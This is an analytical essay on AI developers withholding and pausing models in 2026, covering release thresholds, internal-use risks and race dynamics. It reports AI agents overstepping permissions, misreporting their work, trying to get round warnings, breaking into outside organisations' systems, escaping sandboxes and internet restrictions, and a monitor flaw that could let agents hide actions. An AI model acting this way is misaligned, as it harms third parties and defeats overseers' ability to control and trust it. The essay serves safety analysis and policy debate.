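OpenAI released GPT-6.1 Sol the day after it confirmed the decision. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.1 Sol* says the model nearly matches GPT-6 Astra, the flagship already on sale, at agentic coding, computer use and professional work, for a fifth of the price per token. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI launches GPT-6.1 Sol, a cheaper AI model with near-flagship performance* reports that OpenAI also described the model as more reliable than GPT-6 Sol at respecting users' intentions and safety limits, and said it had seen no attempts to bypass an automated safety reviewer.

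Digital Trends' *OpenAI’s new GPT-6.1 Sol gets surprisingly close to Astra* reports that GPT-6 Sol failed a stress test of safety during computer use 17.4% of the time, compared with 4.3% for GPT-6.1 Sol and 2.4% for Astra. In a test of whether models try to get round warnings, the rates were 64.4%, 23.5% and 17.4%, respectively. The Astra figures appear to be for GPT-6 Astra, although the article treats them as figures for the shelved model.

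GPT-6.1 Sol is therefore better behaved than the previous Sol but worse behaved than the flagship. OpenAI has a reason to compare the new Sol with the previous one, since customers may give the flagship harder work. But if GPT-6.1 Astra would have scored between GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol on these tests, OpenAI withheld the better-behaved of the two new models.

OpenAI had released GPT-5.6 in July. The *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) reports that in agentic coding the model went beyond the user's intent more often than GPT-5.5, "though absolute rates remain low". Mowshowitz, in *GPT-5.6*, read the card as showing that the Sol version was too willing to override users' restrictions and had "a lying problem". The same two kinds of fault later kept GPT-6.1 Astra off the market.

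GPT-5.6's low rates in coding did not carry over to every kind of task. Sol went beyond its authorised target 48% of the time, apparently in a test OpenAI built after the Hugging Face break-in, to see whether a model oversteps when a task is hard or impossible.

In September, Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 with a system card that rates its risk from misalignment as "low", up from "very low" for Claude Opus 5. The higher rating could reflect worse behaviour or just greater ability, since a more capable model with the same tendencies can do more damage when it misbehaves.

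| Model | Comparison with an earlier model | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Went beyond users' intent more often than GPT-5.5 | Released |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Misalignment risk "low", against "very low" for Opus 5 | Released |
| GPT-6.1 Astra | Worse at staying in scope and at reporting its actions | Withheld |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | Better than GPT-6 Sol and worse than GPT-6 Astra on two tests | Released |

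### No worse than before, or below a fixed limit

To decide which faults to tolerate, a developer could require each model to behave no worse than its predecessor, or set a fixed limit on harm and release any model that stays below it. OpenAI's reasoning in July was closer to a fixed limit. In the GPT-5.6 card, it also accepted a predicted 40% rise in sexual content that breaks its rules, because the rate would rise only from 0.05% to 0.07%. In September, OpenAI mentioned both a "bar" and a comparison with the predecessor in its explanation, so it is hard to tell which rule GPT-6.1 Astra failed.

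The two rules can give opposite answers. Expected harm is the number of tasks, multiplied by the share in which the model oversteps, multiplied by the average cost of an overstep. Suppose customers give an old model 1 million tasks a month. It oversteps in 0.2% of them, at an average cost of £50:

1,000,000 × 0.002 × £50 = £100,000 a month

The new model oversteps half as often. Because it is more capable, customers give it ten times as many tasks and trust it with more important ones, so an overstep now costs £200 on average:

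10,000,000 × 0.001 × £200 = £2,000,000 a month

The new model easily passes the comparison with its predecessor, but it does twenty times as much harm. To do no more harm than the old model, it could overstep in at most one in 20,000 tasks (0.005%). A developer with a fixed limit on harm of £500,000 a month would release the old model and withhold the new one.

The comparison can also block a model that is safer than almost anything on the market, for example if the old model oversteps once in a million tasks and the new one twice. Random variation in the tests can block even a model that is no worse than the old one. For GPT-5.6, OpenAI checked for changes in several kinds of prohibited content, using a statistical test with about a 5% chance of wrongly reporting a worsening in each. At that rate, a new model identical to the old one would have a 64% chance of seeming worse on at least one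 of 20 independent measures. A developer could allow for this by tolerating a rate of misbehaviour up to 10% higher than before, but the rate could then almost double over seven releases.

A fixed limit avoids that drift, but the developer has to estimate the harm before release. OpenAI predicts some rates by replaying past ChatGPT conversations with the new model writing the last reply. For GPT-5.5, the typical prediction was off by a factor of about 1.2, which is precise enough for many decisions. But old conversations can't include tasks that customers will only delegate once they have a better model. In the example above, the whole increase in harm comes from the number of tasks and the harm done by each overstep, and the developer would have to guess both.

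A limit on total harm also favours models that few people use. A model that oversteps in 1% of 100,000 tasks, at £200 each, does £200,000 of harm a month and passes, although its rate of overstepping is ten times that of the new model that failed. A limit on harm per task would fail this model, but wouldn't account for how many tasks a popular model performs. An average also doesn't show how severe the worst oversteps are. Harm of £2 million a month could come from 10,000 oversteps at £200 each, which customers could mostly put right, or from one that ruins a company. If employees doing the same work by hand make mistakes that cost £3 million a month, withholding a model that does £2 million of harm increases the total harm.

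Both rules assume that the developer has settled how much freedom the model will have. If it limits the new model to the million tasks its predecessor did, the monthly harm falls to £50,000, half what it was before. A tendency to overstep may therefore be tolerable in an agent that can only draft documents but unacceptable in one that can send payments.

This suggests why poor reporting might disqualify a model that is otherwise only slightly worse. Restricting an agent works best when a person can check its work, which is harder when the agent misstates what it has done. OpenAI could in principle have released GPT-6.1 Astra with tight permissions and independent logs. But it had designed the model to handle complex tasks with less human help, so these limits would have removed much of the reason to buy it.

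### Whether the decision cost OpenAI much

A sceptic could say that OpenAI gave up very little by shelving the model. GPT-6 Astra stayed on sale at full price, a cheaper model of nearly the same ability came out the next day, and the shelved model's base can still become a product. In return, the company gained a public example of restraint while its agents' break-ins were attracting criticism. Hindustan Times reports that Sam Altman told CNBC the next day that "this is a time to put safety and mission first".

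The sceptic is right that the base has kept much of its value. It is less clear that GPT-6.1 Sol replaced the withheld model, GPT-6.1 Astra, because OpenAI compares Sol with GPT-6 Astra, which GPT-6.1 Astra was supposed to improve on. OpenAI also had to admit that its newest flagship was more deceptive than the last one, which is bad publicity for a company that sells agents. In any case, the decision isn't insincere just because OpenAI lost little by it, since a developer should want to find faults while it still has a good model to sell. But because OpenAI lost little, we can infer little from this case about what it would do if withholding a model put its position or a large part of its revenue at risk.

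OpenAI could help settle the matter by publishing GPT-6.1 Astra's results on the tests it reported for GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol. A large increase in overstepping would make the decision look necessary, while a difference within the margin of error would suggest that the company gave up a minor upgrade for other reasons. Dated records would show whether OpenAI set its standard before it saw the results. Its sales forecasts for the model would show how much it expected to lose. Records of employees' use would show whether it thought the faults mattered inside the company too.

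The models OpenAI builds from the same base will provide further evidence. If one goes on sale after a few weeks of retraining and passes only the tests its predecessor failed, Barez's warning will apply and the sceptic's case will be stronger. If OpenAI identifies the cause, and outside testers find that the improvement holds in situations the company didn't train for, the delay will have achieved something. AISI has since tested a model called GPT-6.2 Astra. Its scores for staying in scope and reporting its actions would be especially informative if OpenAI built it on the shelved base.

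## Pausing training and use inside the company

OpenAI withheld GPT-6.1 Astra from its customers, but withholding a model from customers doesn't stop employees from using it. The model may still be running on the developer's network, with a terminal, a browser and access to the code for its successor. Some people at OpenAI and Anthropic have discussed keeping future frontier models for internal use only, and Anthropic replied that this would not make a model safe. If Anthropic is right, a developer worried about a model may also have to pause its training, testing or internal use.

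### What a model can do before release

A model with tools can act on real systems even if the company hasn't released it. In August 2026 OpenAI said it had regarded internal deployments and frontier reinforcement learning runs as its highest-risk workloads, because they can combine advanced abilities with tools, sensitive systems and network access. Even so, it had not monitored every training run and internal use that involved tools. An internal model may also have fewer restrictions than a public one, because testers switch off classifiers to measure a model's full ability. An internal model can also affect later models, for example by writing their code or training data.

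The argument is weaker for misuse. A company has fewer employees than customers and knows who they are, so a criminal would first have to steal an account or the weights. The developer can also shut down every copy of an internal model unless someone has stolen the weights. Keeping a model internal therefore removes some risks, but it does little about the model's mistakes and misalignment, which can do more damage when the model has more access.

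### Break-ins during training and testing

Agents from four frontier developers broke into other organisations' systems in 2026. KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model* lists the main cases. On 21 July OpenAI announced that its agents had hacked Hugging Face, which had detected the intrusion a week earlier. On 30 July Anthropic said that Claude had hacked three organisations, which it declined to name. Anthropic found these cases by reviewing 141,000 evaluation runs.

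In August Meta said that its Muse model had hacked another company during cybersecurity testing by Irregular, an outside security firm. On 18 September Google reported that Gemini had hacked three companies during a cybersecurity test in May. It disclosed this only after the *Wall Street Journal* asked about it.

OpenAI's models also gained unintended access to Australian government websites during internal training and testing. According to InfoCom, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, apologised and admitted that the company had responded poorly. By late October, OpenAI had told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity tied to its agents (Reuters, *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul*, BNN Bloomberg, 2026).

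All these cases arose in training or testing, so neither refusing to release the models nor banning employees from using them for everyday work would have prevented this kind of harm. The cases don't prove that customers' agents behave better. Cybersecurity tests tell agents to attack something, which makes an attack on the wrong target more likely. Developers also keep detailed records of their own runs, while a small business may never notice that its agent did something similar.

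### What each pause stopped

The developers responded with several pauses, which differed in what they covered.

| Developer and dates | Trigger | What stopped | Condition for restarting |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, disclosed in July | A long-running model took unwanted actions during limited employee use | Employees' access to that model | New tests based on the failures, and further training |
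| OpenAI, from July | The Hugging Face break-in | Use of frontier models in research clusters where they could run code or reach the internet | Separate clearance for each workload |
| OpenAI, two weeks, announced on 18 August | The break-in, and signs that Astra might have Critical cyber abilities | Reinforcement learning on the latest models intended for release | More secure research environments and wider monitoring |
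| OpenAI, until 28 August | The same concerns | Its largest planned frontier reinforcement learning run | More evidence of alignment, partly from smaller runs |
| OpenAI, 20 September to 1 October | A model in training reached the internet | Training, evaluation and tool use by its most capable models | Software fixes, tighter network limits, and better monitoring and shutdown systems |
| Anthropic, November to January at the earliest | No incident, but a decision to improve security and alignment first | Pre-training of its next frontier model | Anthropic's own satisfaction with its progress |

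On 31 August, a month after disclosing its three break-ins, Anthropic said that over the summer it had halted external cyber evaluations and had paused its higher-risk reinforcement learning environments for several weeks.

OpenAI's August pause applied only to reinforcement learning on models intended for release. The company continued smaller training runs and evaluations to study the models' behaviour and check its safeguards, because it needed this evidence before restarting the largest run. It also moved safety and alignment work into the new, more secure environments first.

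OpenAI also introduced a rule that can trigger much shorter pauses. Its monitoring system aims to alert staff within 30 minutes of detecting something worrying. If the system has detected a likely breach of a critical security boundary, staff are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within another 30 minutes that the alarm is false. An agent could carry on for an hour after the system detected a problem. At one action every ten seconds, that is 360 actions, or 36,000 for a group of 100 agents. The rule also works only if the system detects the problem, and Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) points out that a model's written reasoning is not always a reliable guide.

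### How OpenAI's September pause ended

The September pause began after an agent doing a search task in training found a gap in OpenAI's internet restrictions and contacted a public chatbot. The incident exposed users' images, according to 凤凰网's *Anthropic之后OpenAI也呼吁放缓AI发展* (2026), a Chinese report that relays TechCrunch's reporting. OpenAI resumed training on 1 October but did not announce this until 23 October. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* quotes the company as saying that it restarted reinforcement learning and internal use of its frontier models on 1 October.

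Before restarting, OpenAI had teams of agents try to break out of its research environments. The agents escaped from sandboxes, moved between systems, reached the live internet and communicated across barriers meant to isolate them. OpenAI fixed the flaws and reported them to the makers of the affected software. InfoCom reports that its models now train on a stored copy of the web.

OpenAI says its agents found no route to the internet that they could "trivially exploit" while hiding from its monitors. This does not rule out a harder route that a more determined agent could find. Reuters attributes the original escape to a configuration error, while InfoCom says OpenAI could not identify the exact route. If InfoCom is right, OpenAI restarted after closing every gap its agents had found, without knowing whether the model had escaped through one of them.

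On 22 October, METR and Redwood Research, another safety research group, said they had found several vulnerabilities in OpenAI's internal system during a pilot review earlier in the year. Agents could have used one of them to hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. OpenAI said it had since fixed all the vulnerabilities that affected its production safeguards, but the two groups had not verified this.

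OpenAI began selling GPT-6.1 Sol during the pause, on 29 September, two days before training resumed. The pause didn't cover GPT-6.1 Astra either, according to a *Wall Street Journal* report that Mowshowitz quotes in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*. Selling one model while pausing training on others is reasonable if the danger came from the training environment, but it means outsiders can learn little from a pause about which models are in use.

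OpenAI later said that the pause hurt it competitively. Its product launches that month show no sign of this, but losing 11 days of training would affect later models, and outsiders don't know when OpenAI planned to release those.

### Anthropic's measures of November 2026

Anthropic announced its own slowdown on 30 November in Amodei's second essay on pacing. It had moved the start of pre-training for its next frontier model from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks. If Anthropic isn't satisfied with its progress on safety and security in January, it will wait longer, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*.

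Mynavi News, a Japanese outlet, gives the fullest account of how Anthropic is using the time. In recent months Anthropic has moved several dozen technical employees, mainly from its reinforcement learning, pre-training and inference teams, to safety and related work, and it is moving more than 100 others. Together they are a small part of the workforce, but probably a much larger part of the teams that build new models. Staff must now train and run the company's most sensitive models on computing clusters with tightly restricted access, which makes the weights harder to steal. Anthropic is also reviewing its reinforcement learning environments and pre-training data, and says it has found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems.

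Anthropic also postponed the full internal deployment of one frontier model, which most directly addresses the danger of a model that employees can use but the public can't. The postponement seems to have limited employees' use of the model without ending it. With general releases paused as well, Anthropic is now holding back the training of one model, the full internal use of another, and the release of models it might otherwise sell.

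Amodei says the delays to internal and commercial launches were costly, according to Scripps News. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) quotes him as calling six weeks "very substantial" in so close a race. Anthropic's shares rose almost 16% that day, the Associated Press reported on WPXI, but the rise is poor evidence about the cost of the delays because an index provider was adding the shares to its global indexes at the close, which forced some funds to buy.

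Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a sceptical newsletter article, objects that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original date or will see the day training starts. The reported length of the delay is also hard to check. A six-week delay to 1 January fits a planned start around 20 November, but if Anthropic had planned to start on 1 November, the delay would be almost nine weeks.

The same article provides the best evidence that the delay is real. Anthropic stated in its prospectus of 26 October that it had recently decided to postpone pre-training a new model "for more than a month" to protect its weights better. A false statement in a prospectus carries legal risk, so the author accepts that Anthropic did postpone something. The prospectus also shows that Anthropic made the decision at least five weeks before Amodei publicly presented it as a safety measure.

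### How quickly Anthropic's models are improving

A six-week delay prevents more progress when the company is moving faster. Anthropic let METR examine its pace from 12 August to 29 October, with access to data on training, computing power and unreleased models, and interviews with staff. METR published its findings on 5 November. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports METR's main finding, that Anthropic is improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025.

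The estimate comes from an index that combines a model's scores on many benchmarks. METR compared how fast Anthropic's scores on the index rose before and after October 2025 and found that the later rate was 1.9 times the earlier one, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Because METR also doubts how well the index measures progress, it gives a wider range of 1.3 to 3 for the true figure.

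METR is confident that faster growth in computing power did not cause the acceleration. It attributes about 80% of it to the use of AI in Anthropic's research, but is very unsure of that number. On a simple reading, the pace would have risen to only about 1.2 times the old rate without AI, instead of 1.9 times. Anthropic's researchers still direct the work and mostly use the models as assistants, but METR saw signs that fully autonomous contributions would soon matter more.

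The finding supports the concern about internal use because customers could not buy the models involved. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, Anthropic finished training three such models in July, August to September, and September to October. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz points out that someone who looked only at public models could argue that the rate of progress had barely changed. The system card for Claude Haiku 5.5 gave an earlier estimate of 1.7 times, and METR's is higher because it includes newer unreleased models.

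The figure may exaggerate the improvement in real work, because the benchmarks favour tasks that are easy to check. Progress in the comparison period may also have been unusually slow, which would make the later rate look better. The figure could instead be too low if AI soon automates more of the research. In informal polls, employees said the latest internal model made them about 12 times as productive, but METR considered this very weak evidence. Even if people write code that much faster, they may still have to wait for training runs to finish.

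Outsiders also have to take much of the review on trust. Anthropic had the right to remove confidential information, and METR says Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR found most useful. According to METR's *Featured Research*, METR does not accept payment for risk assessments, but companies including Anthropic give it access to models and let it use them for free.

At this pace, a six-week delay prevents less progress than it seems to. Even if Anthropic had made no progress for six weeks of the past year, its average rate for the year would still have been about 1.7 times the old one (1.9 × 46 ÷ 52). Its smaller-scale research also continues during the delay. *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (UA.News, 2026) reports that Amodei admitted this will make up for some of the lost time, but not all. Researchers can test new training methods on small models and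 use the best methods in the big run in January. The next model will arrive later, but may be better than the one Anthropic would have trained in November.

### A wait before a model helps to build its successor

Anthropic is also trying out a 14-day wait between finishing training a model that advances the frontier and using it in research meant to make future models more capable. The wait gives people time to study a new model before it affects the next one. Amodei calls this a first step towards a speed limit that would prevent full recursive self-improvement, in which AI improves itself without human involvement. He wants the law to require a wait of about 60 to 90 days after a large gain in capability, and to let a regulator extend it.

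Suppose a new frontier model arrives every 90 days. A 14-day wait before using it takes up about 16% of that cycle, and a 60-day wait takes up two thirds. With a 90-day wait, the company could start using each model only when the next one was due.

The wait slows research by less than those percentages, because older models can still help. If the newest model makes research *g* times as fast as its predecessor did, a team that waits *w* days does only as much work in that time as it could have done in *w* ÷ *g* days with the new model. It therefore loses *w* × (1 − 1/*g*) days.

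| Length of wait | Share of a 90-day cycle | Days lost if the new model speeds up research by 20% | Days lost if it doubles the speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 days | 16% | About 2 | 7 |
| 60 days | 67% | 10 | 30 |
| 90 days | 100% | 15 | 45 |

The 20% column is probably closer to the present. If AI alone raised Anthropic's pace to about 1.7 times the old rate over four generations of models, each generation added roughly 15%. At that rate, Anthropic's trial would set the company back about two days per model, much less than the six-week delay. Part of the wait may not slow the company at all, because it needs time to test a new model anyway. If the tests took ten days, the rule would delay use of the model by only four more days.

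The rule would matter more if models came close to building their successors alone. If a model could do this in a day, there could be hundreds of generations in a year without a wait. If every model first had to wait 14 days, there could be at most 26, and with a 90-day wait at most four. This is the best argument for adopting the rule while models are modest assistants and it is a small burden on a company, because the burden will be much larger if models come to do most of the research.

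Anthropic may produce new models more often than the assumed one every 90 days. The three internal models that METR examined finished training roughly one to two months apart. If the interval is 45 days and every model counts as an advance, a 14-day wait takes up 31% of the cycle. With a 60-day wait, a model could then start helping only 15 days after its successor finished training. The law would have to define what counts as a large gain in capability, because otherwise a developer could avoid the wait by dividing one big improvement into several small ones.

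A waiting period after training would need a definition of when training ends. Otherwise, a company could start the period after the main training run and keep adjusting the model during it, or use an unfinished version for research before it begins.

### Research that the wait allows

Anthropic exempts safety, security and alignment research from the 14-day wait once it has confirmed that the model is safe to use internally. Without this exemption, the people who check the new model's behaviour and defend the company's network would have to use weaker tools, while older models continued to speed up capability research. OpenAI needed a similar exemption in September, when it had agents attack its research environments during a pause that covered tool use by its most capable models.

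Safety work is hard to separate from capabilities work because the same work can serve both purposes. Suppose a safety team asks the new model to find training tasks in which agents can earn points by cheating. Fixing those tasks makes the next model more honest but also more capable, because it has to learn the real skill to earn the points. Anthropic's automated researchers, which searched for ways to reduce deception, could also search for ways to improve coding if someone changed the scoring. Tech Trenches objects that the company itself draws the line between exempt and forbidden work.

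Anthropic could make the line clearer by letting the new model do safety research immediately, but keeping the results out of its successor's training until the wait ends. Staff could still use the results to examine and repair the new model and to secure the network. The drawback is that safety improvements would reach the next model later. A 14-day delay would matter little, but a 90-day delay could mean training a whole generation without those improvements.

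## Competition and the case for holding back alone

A developer that postpones a training run, or makes a new model wait before it helps to build the next one, gives its rivals time to catch up. Some people in the industry conclude that restraint by one company is pointless or worse. Their argument has three premises:

1. If one developer holds a model back, a rival will soon release something equivalent.
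2. The careful company then loses revenue, and with it influence over how others build AI.
3. The public faces the same dangerous abilities as before, but from a developer that takes fewer precautions.

On this view, total risk doesn't fall and may rise. Anthropic used a version of this argument when it made its promise to pause depend on what its competitors do.

### Whether a rival fills the gap

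Google kept launching models while its competitors held back. It announced Gemini 4 Argon on 30 September, the day before OpenAI ended its training pause. Freedom Bunker counted four Gemini 4 launches by 18 November, the last of which was Gemini 4 Neon, which Google reportedly ranks first on an index of coding agents. That count still needs confirmation from Google. If it is right, the launches would show that Google didn't slow down, but not that it sped up to exploit the delay, because it had probably trained most of these models before Anthropic postponed its next training run.

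The companies that held back also kept selling new models. Actualno's *Страх от загуба на контрол* (2026), a Bulgarian report, notes that OpenAI and Anthropic both continued to release leading models after September, and that they said they meant to slow their work rather than stop it.

Rivals do fill the gap left by a withheld model, usually within months. But a rival's model can match the withheld one in ability without sharing its faults. If a company holds a model back because it is too good at breaking into computers, a competitor's equally skilled model brings the same danger. OpenAI, by contrast, shelved GPT-6.1 Astra because it overstepped its permissions and misreported its work. A competitor's model might write code just as well without doing either.

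Competition limits what a delay can achieve, but even a temporary delay can be useful. Suppose a rival will match a company's model in four months whatever the company does. If the company waits those four months, attackers get the model's abilities four months later than they otherwise would.

### What the careful company loses

OpenAI said in November that its September pause came at "a real competitive cost", but gave no figure. Business Today's *Sam Altman warns of AI takeover* reports its president, Greg Brockman, saying that after the Hugging Face break-in the company paused 25% of its production engineering projects and moved the engineers to securing its systems. That is a real expense, but it doesn't show whether any customers left.

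Anthropic's share price seems to be evidence that restraint is not costly, since one might otherwise expect investors to sell. The shares rose 15.9% on 30 November, the day Amodei announced the delay to the company's next training run. (Actualno cites CNBC for a rise of 5% that Monday, perhaps measured earlier in the day.)

One day's share price can't settle this, because too much else happened that day. Some funds were buying only because of the index change. In the same essay, Amodei wrote that Claude had sped up Anthropic's replacement of outside software with its own. Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026) reports that shares in Salesforce, Adobe and Workday fell during trading as that passage drew attention. Investors who expected Anthropic to take business from those companies had a reason to buy Anthropic shares unrelated to safety.

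Anthropic's prospectus had also disclosed a delay of more than a month, so the share price may already have reflected some of the cost. And Amodei was asking for laws that would slow his competitors too, which could raise the company's expected profits. Isolating the delay's effect would require estimating how the shares would have moved without it, which is difficult with less than two weeks of trading data. For a company worth about $1.5 trillion, a 15.9% rise is more than $200 billion, which is hard to attribute to a training run starting six weeks late.

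### A mathematical model of the race

The claim that total risk won't fall depends on how rivals respond. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a simple model of this, in which *n* teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability, *c*, a random number between 0 and μ, and chooses a safety level, *s*, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is *c* − *s*, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's project succeeds with probability *s* and otherwise ends in disaster.

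Every team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* stands for enmity. A team with *e* = 0 doesn't mind who wins, while a team with *e* = 1 thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. When μ is high, skill matters more than skimping on safety. Armstrong and colleagues look for the Nash equilibrium, a set of choices in which no team can gain by changing only its own choice.

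Setting μ at 1.5 in their formulas gives these chances of disaster:

| What each team knows | Two teams, *e* = 1 | Five teams, *e* = 1 | Two teams, *e* = 0.5 | Five teams, *e* = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No team's capability, not even its own | 25% | 70% | 0% | 40% |
| Only its own capability | 50% | 75% | 33% | 58% |
| Every team's capability | 52% | 75% | 30% | 54% |

In every row, the race is more dangerous with five teams than with two, and with high enmity than with low. But having more teams can slightly reduce the risk when teams know only their own capability and skill matters a great deal. With μ at 4 and *e* at 0.5, the risk falls from 4.7% with two teams to 4.0% with five, because only weak teams cut corners in that situation and the best of five teams is rarely weak.

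Armstrong and colleagues were surprised to find that, in their model, the race is safest when teams know neither their own capabilities nor their rivals'. A team that knows it is weak has a reason to take risks to go faster, and a leader that knows a rival is close behind has to drop precautions to stay ahead.

### Two developers, with numbers

Suppose developer A has a capability of 0.9 and developer B has 0.7, and both know this. Enmity is 0.4, so each values the other's success at 0.6.

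If A chooses a safety level of 0.8, its score is 0.1. B can then win by setting its own safety just below 0.6, which is worth about 0.6 to it. Staying behind is worth only 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.48, so B chooses the lower safety level and overtakes A.

To stay ahead, A lowers its safety level until B has nothing to gain by overtaking. If A's safety level is 0.5, B would have to go below 0.3 to win. Winning would then be worth at most 0.3 to B, and staying behind is worth 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.3. A therefore settles at 0.5 and wins the race, with a 50% chance of disaster. In general, the leader's safety level is the capability gap divided by the enmity (here 0.2 ÷ 0.4), up to a maximum of 1.

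Armstrong and colleagues calculate only the equilibrium. The same payoffs also show what would happen if A publicly fixed its safety level and kept to it even if that meant losing.

| A's fixed safety level | B's best reply | Winner | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | Stay behind | A | 50% |
| 0.6 | Just under 0.4 | B | 60% |
| 0.8 | Just under 0.6 | B | 40% |
| 1.0 | Just under 0.8 | B | 20% |

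When two developers, A and B, compete, slight restraint by A increases total risk because B overtakes A with fewer precautions than A would have taken. If A holds back a lot, it loses, but total risk falls because B can win without skipping many precautions. One company's restraint can therefore reduce total risk when there are two developers, at least if that restraint is strong.

The result changes if there is a third developer, C, with a capability of 0.65. If A holds its safety at 1.0, B now has to stay ahead of C, which is only 0.05 behind, so B's safety drops to 0.05 ÷ 0.4 = 0.125. The chance of disaster rises to 87.5%, compared with 50% if A had raced. One company's restraint is therefore most likely to backfire when several rivals are close together behind it, which is roughly the position of the leading American developers.

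### Where the model fits badly

The model has one race, one winner and one decision about safety, but real developers release AI systems every few months and earn money from each. *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings* (2020) describes a later model with many rounds, in which teams share the income from intermediate products and choose in each round whether to take precautions. In a repeated game, a company can respond to its rival's last choice, so restraint in one round may affect the next.

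Armstrong and colleagues also assume that only the winner of the race can cause a disaster. But in 2026, agents from four different developers broke into other organisations' systems, and it made little difference which company was ahead. Precautions also don't always slow a developer down, since businesses will pay more for an agent that stays within its permissions.

The result on information assumes that the teams have no agreement. If developers have agreed to slow down, each needs to know whether the others are complying. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) cites a model by Fudenberg and Koh in which hidden capabilities make a slower pace harder to sustain. So although publishing progress can intensify an unregulated race, it can also be necessary for ending one.

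Gan's own model is closer to present conditions. Three companies divide their computing power among serving customers, safety work and research into more capable models, and a catastrophe at any of them destroys the prize for all. If they race at full speed, they take 18 months to get from AI that automates coding to AI that surpasses experts in every field, with a 75% chance of catastrophe. A common limit on research would lengthen this to 69 months and cut the risk to about 4%. If only one company adopts the slower pace, the others also slow down, but by less, and the industry gets only part of the benefit.

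In Gan's analysis, restraint by one company reduces risk, but by much less than a common rule does. The exact figures deserve little weight, because Gan took the 18 months and the 75% from a scenario by the AI Futures Project and set the intensity of competition so that racing companies would choose the assumed speed. If the chance of catastrophe at full speed is 25% rather than 75%, competition for the prize explains less of the gap between racing and a common rule.

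In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), human participants' choices depended on their opponent's earlier choices, and those who were behind chose unsafe development more often. The first finding supports the hope that one developer's restraint will encourage restraint in others. The second suggests that a company should hold back while it is ahead, since it will be more tempted to neglect safety once it has fallen behind. However, a laboratory game is very different from a company's decision-making, and the participants had far less to lose.

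### Reasons to hold back anyway

Even a company that expects rivals to carry on can use a delay to help defenders, as Anthropic did when it gave software makers Mythos Preview two months before a public version existed. This argument for delay holds even if rivals catch up, and depends only on how well defenders use the time.

A company is also responsible for the harm its product does, even if customers would otherwise have bought an equally bad product elsewhere. Amodei wants the law to keep this principle. Mowshowitz quotes him as saying that AI companies should be held responsible for harm they cause by failing to take reasonable care, even if they have complied with safety legislation. This argument for holding back is strongest when the developer knows about the fault. It is weaker if withholding the model would predictably drive customers to something more dangerous, because the company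 would then have to count that harm too.

The effect of precedent is harder to assess. A company that withholds a model shows that a business can survive doing so, and makes it awkward for the next company to say that it had no choice. Competitors do copy one another. After Amodei called in September for outside evaluators with access like an employee's, Sam Altman said OpenAI would match Anthropic's commitment. Mowshowitz recounts in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that when OpenAI published measurements of how well its models predict text, Microsoft reported a comparable figure for one of its own.

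But a company can admit evaluators and publish a number without slowing its models. According to Outlook India's *Why AI's Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started*, Elon Musk said only "Dario is right", and he committed xAI to nothing. Even Anthropic told investors in its prospectus that its call to pace the frontier "does not describe our own model development or release timelines". Companies have so far copied the easier measures, and there is much less evidence that one developer's delay leads another to delay.

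### China and the White House

Mark Zuckerberg sees no need for an industry-wide slowdown. ETV Bharat's *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns* (2026) reports that he pointed to Meta's own postponement of a model. In effect, he is defending restraint by individual companies, which works if each developer notices its own faults and is able to act on them. It doesn't address dangers caused by the pace of the whole industry.

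Donald Trump has ruled out a government-imposed slowdown. In late September, he said the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes" and vowed never to "stifle" AI, according to CBS News and the Associated Press. Six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence that month. It commits them to safety controls and audits, but Gan points out that it has no penalties and sets no limit on speed. In his model, the accord doesn't slow the race because each company still gains as much as before by going faster.

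Opponents of a slowdown also argue that if American developers wait, Chinese ones will overtake them. Amodei shares this fear and cites it as one reason for rejecting a complete halt. He proposes slowing China's progress. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* lists ways to do this: limits on exports of advanced chips and chipmaking equipment, better protection against model theft, and measures against copying a model by training on its outputs.

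By his estimate, American companies are rarely more than six to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones. A six-week delay uses up about an eighth to a quarter of such a lead. One delay would leave most of the lead in place, but if every new model brought another and Chinese developers never slowed, a six-month lead would be gone after four or five. Competition with China is therefore a weak argument against Anthropic's delay but a much stronger one against repeated delays without an international agreement.

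Amodei also wants the United States to pursue such an agreement with China, and the two countries have set up a hotline for reporting incidents. There is a tension in his approach, because China has less reason to accept a common pace from a country that is restricting its chip supply. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) adds that racing leaves less time for safety research, makes cooperation on safety harder and encourages secrecy.

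### Amodei's principles for legislation

If restraint by one company achieves only part of what a common rule would, the obvious remedy is a rule that binds every company. Companies can't arrange this among themselves without legal risk, because competition law generally forbids rivals to agree to restrict what they produce. Amodei says some forms of coordination would need the government's support.

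His November essay proposes a law with five elements, including the waiting period before a new model helps to build its successor. Diario TI's Spanish-language report *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* describes the other four.

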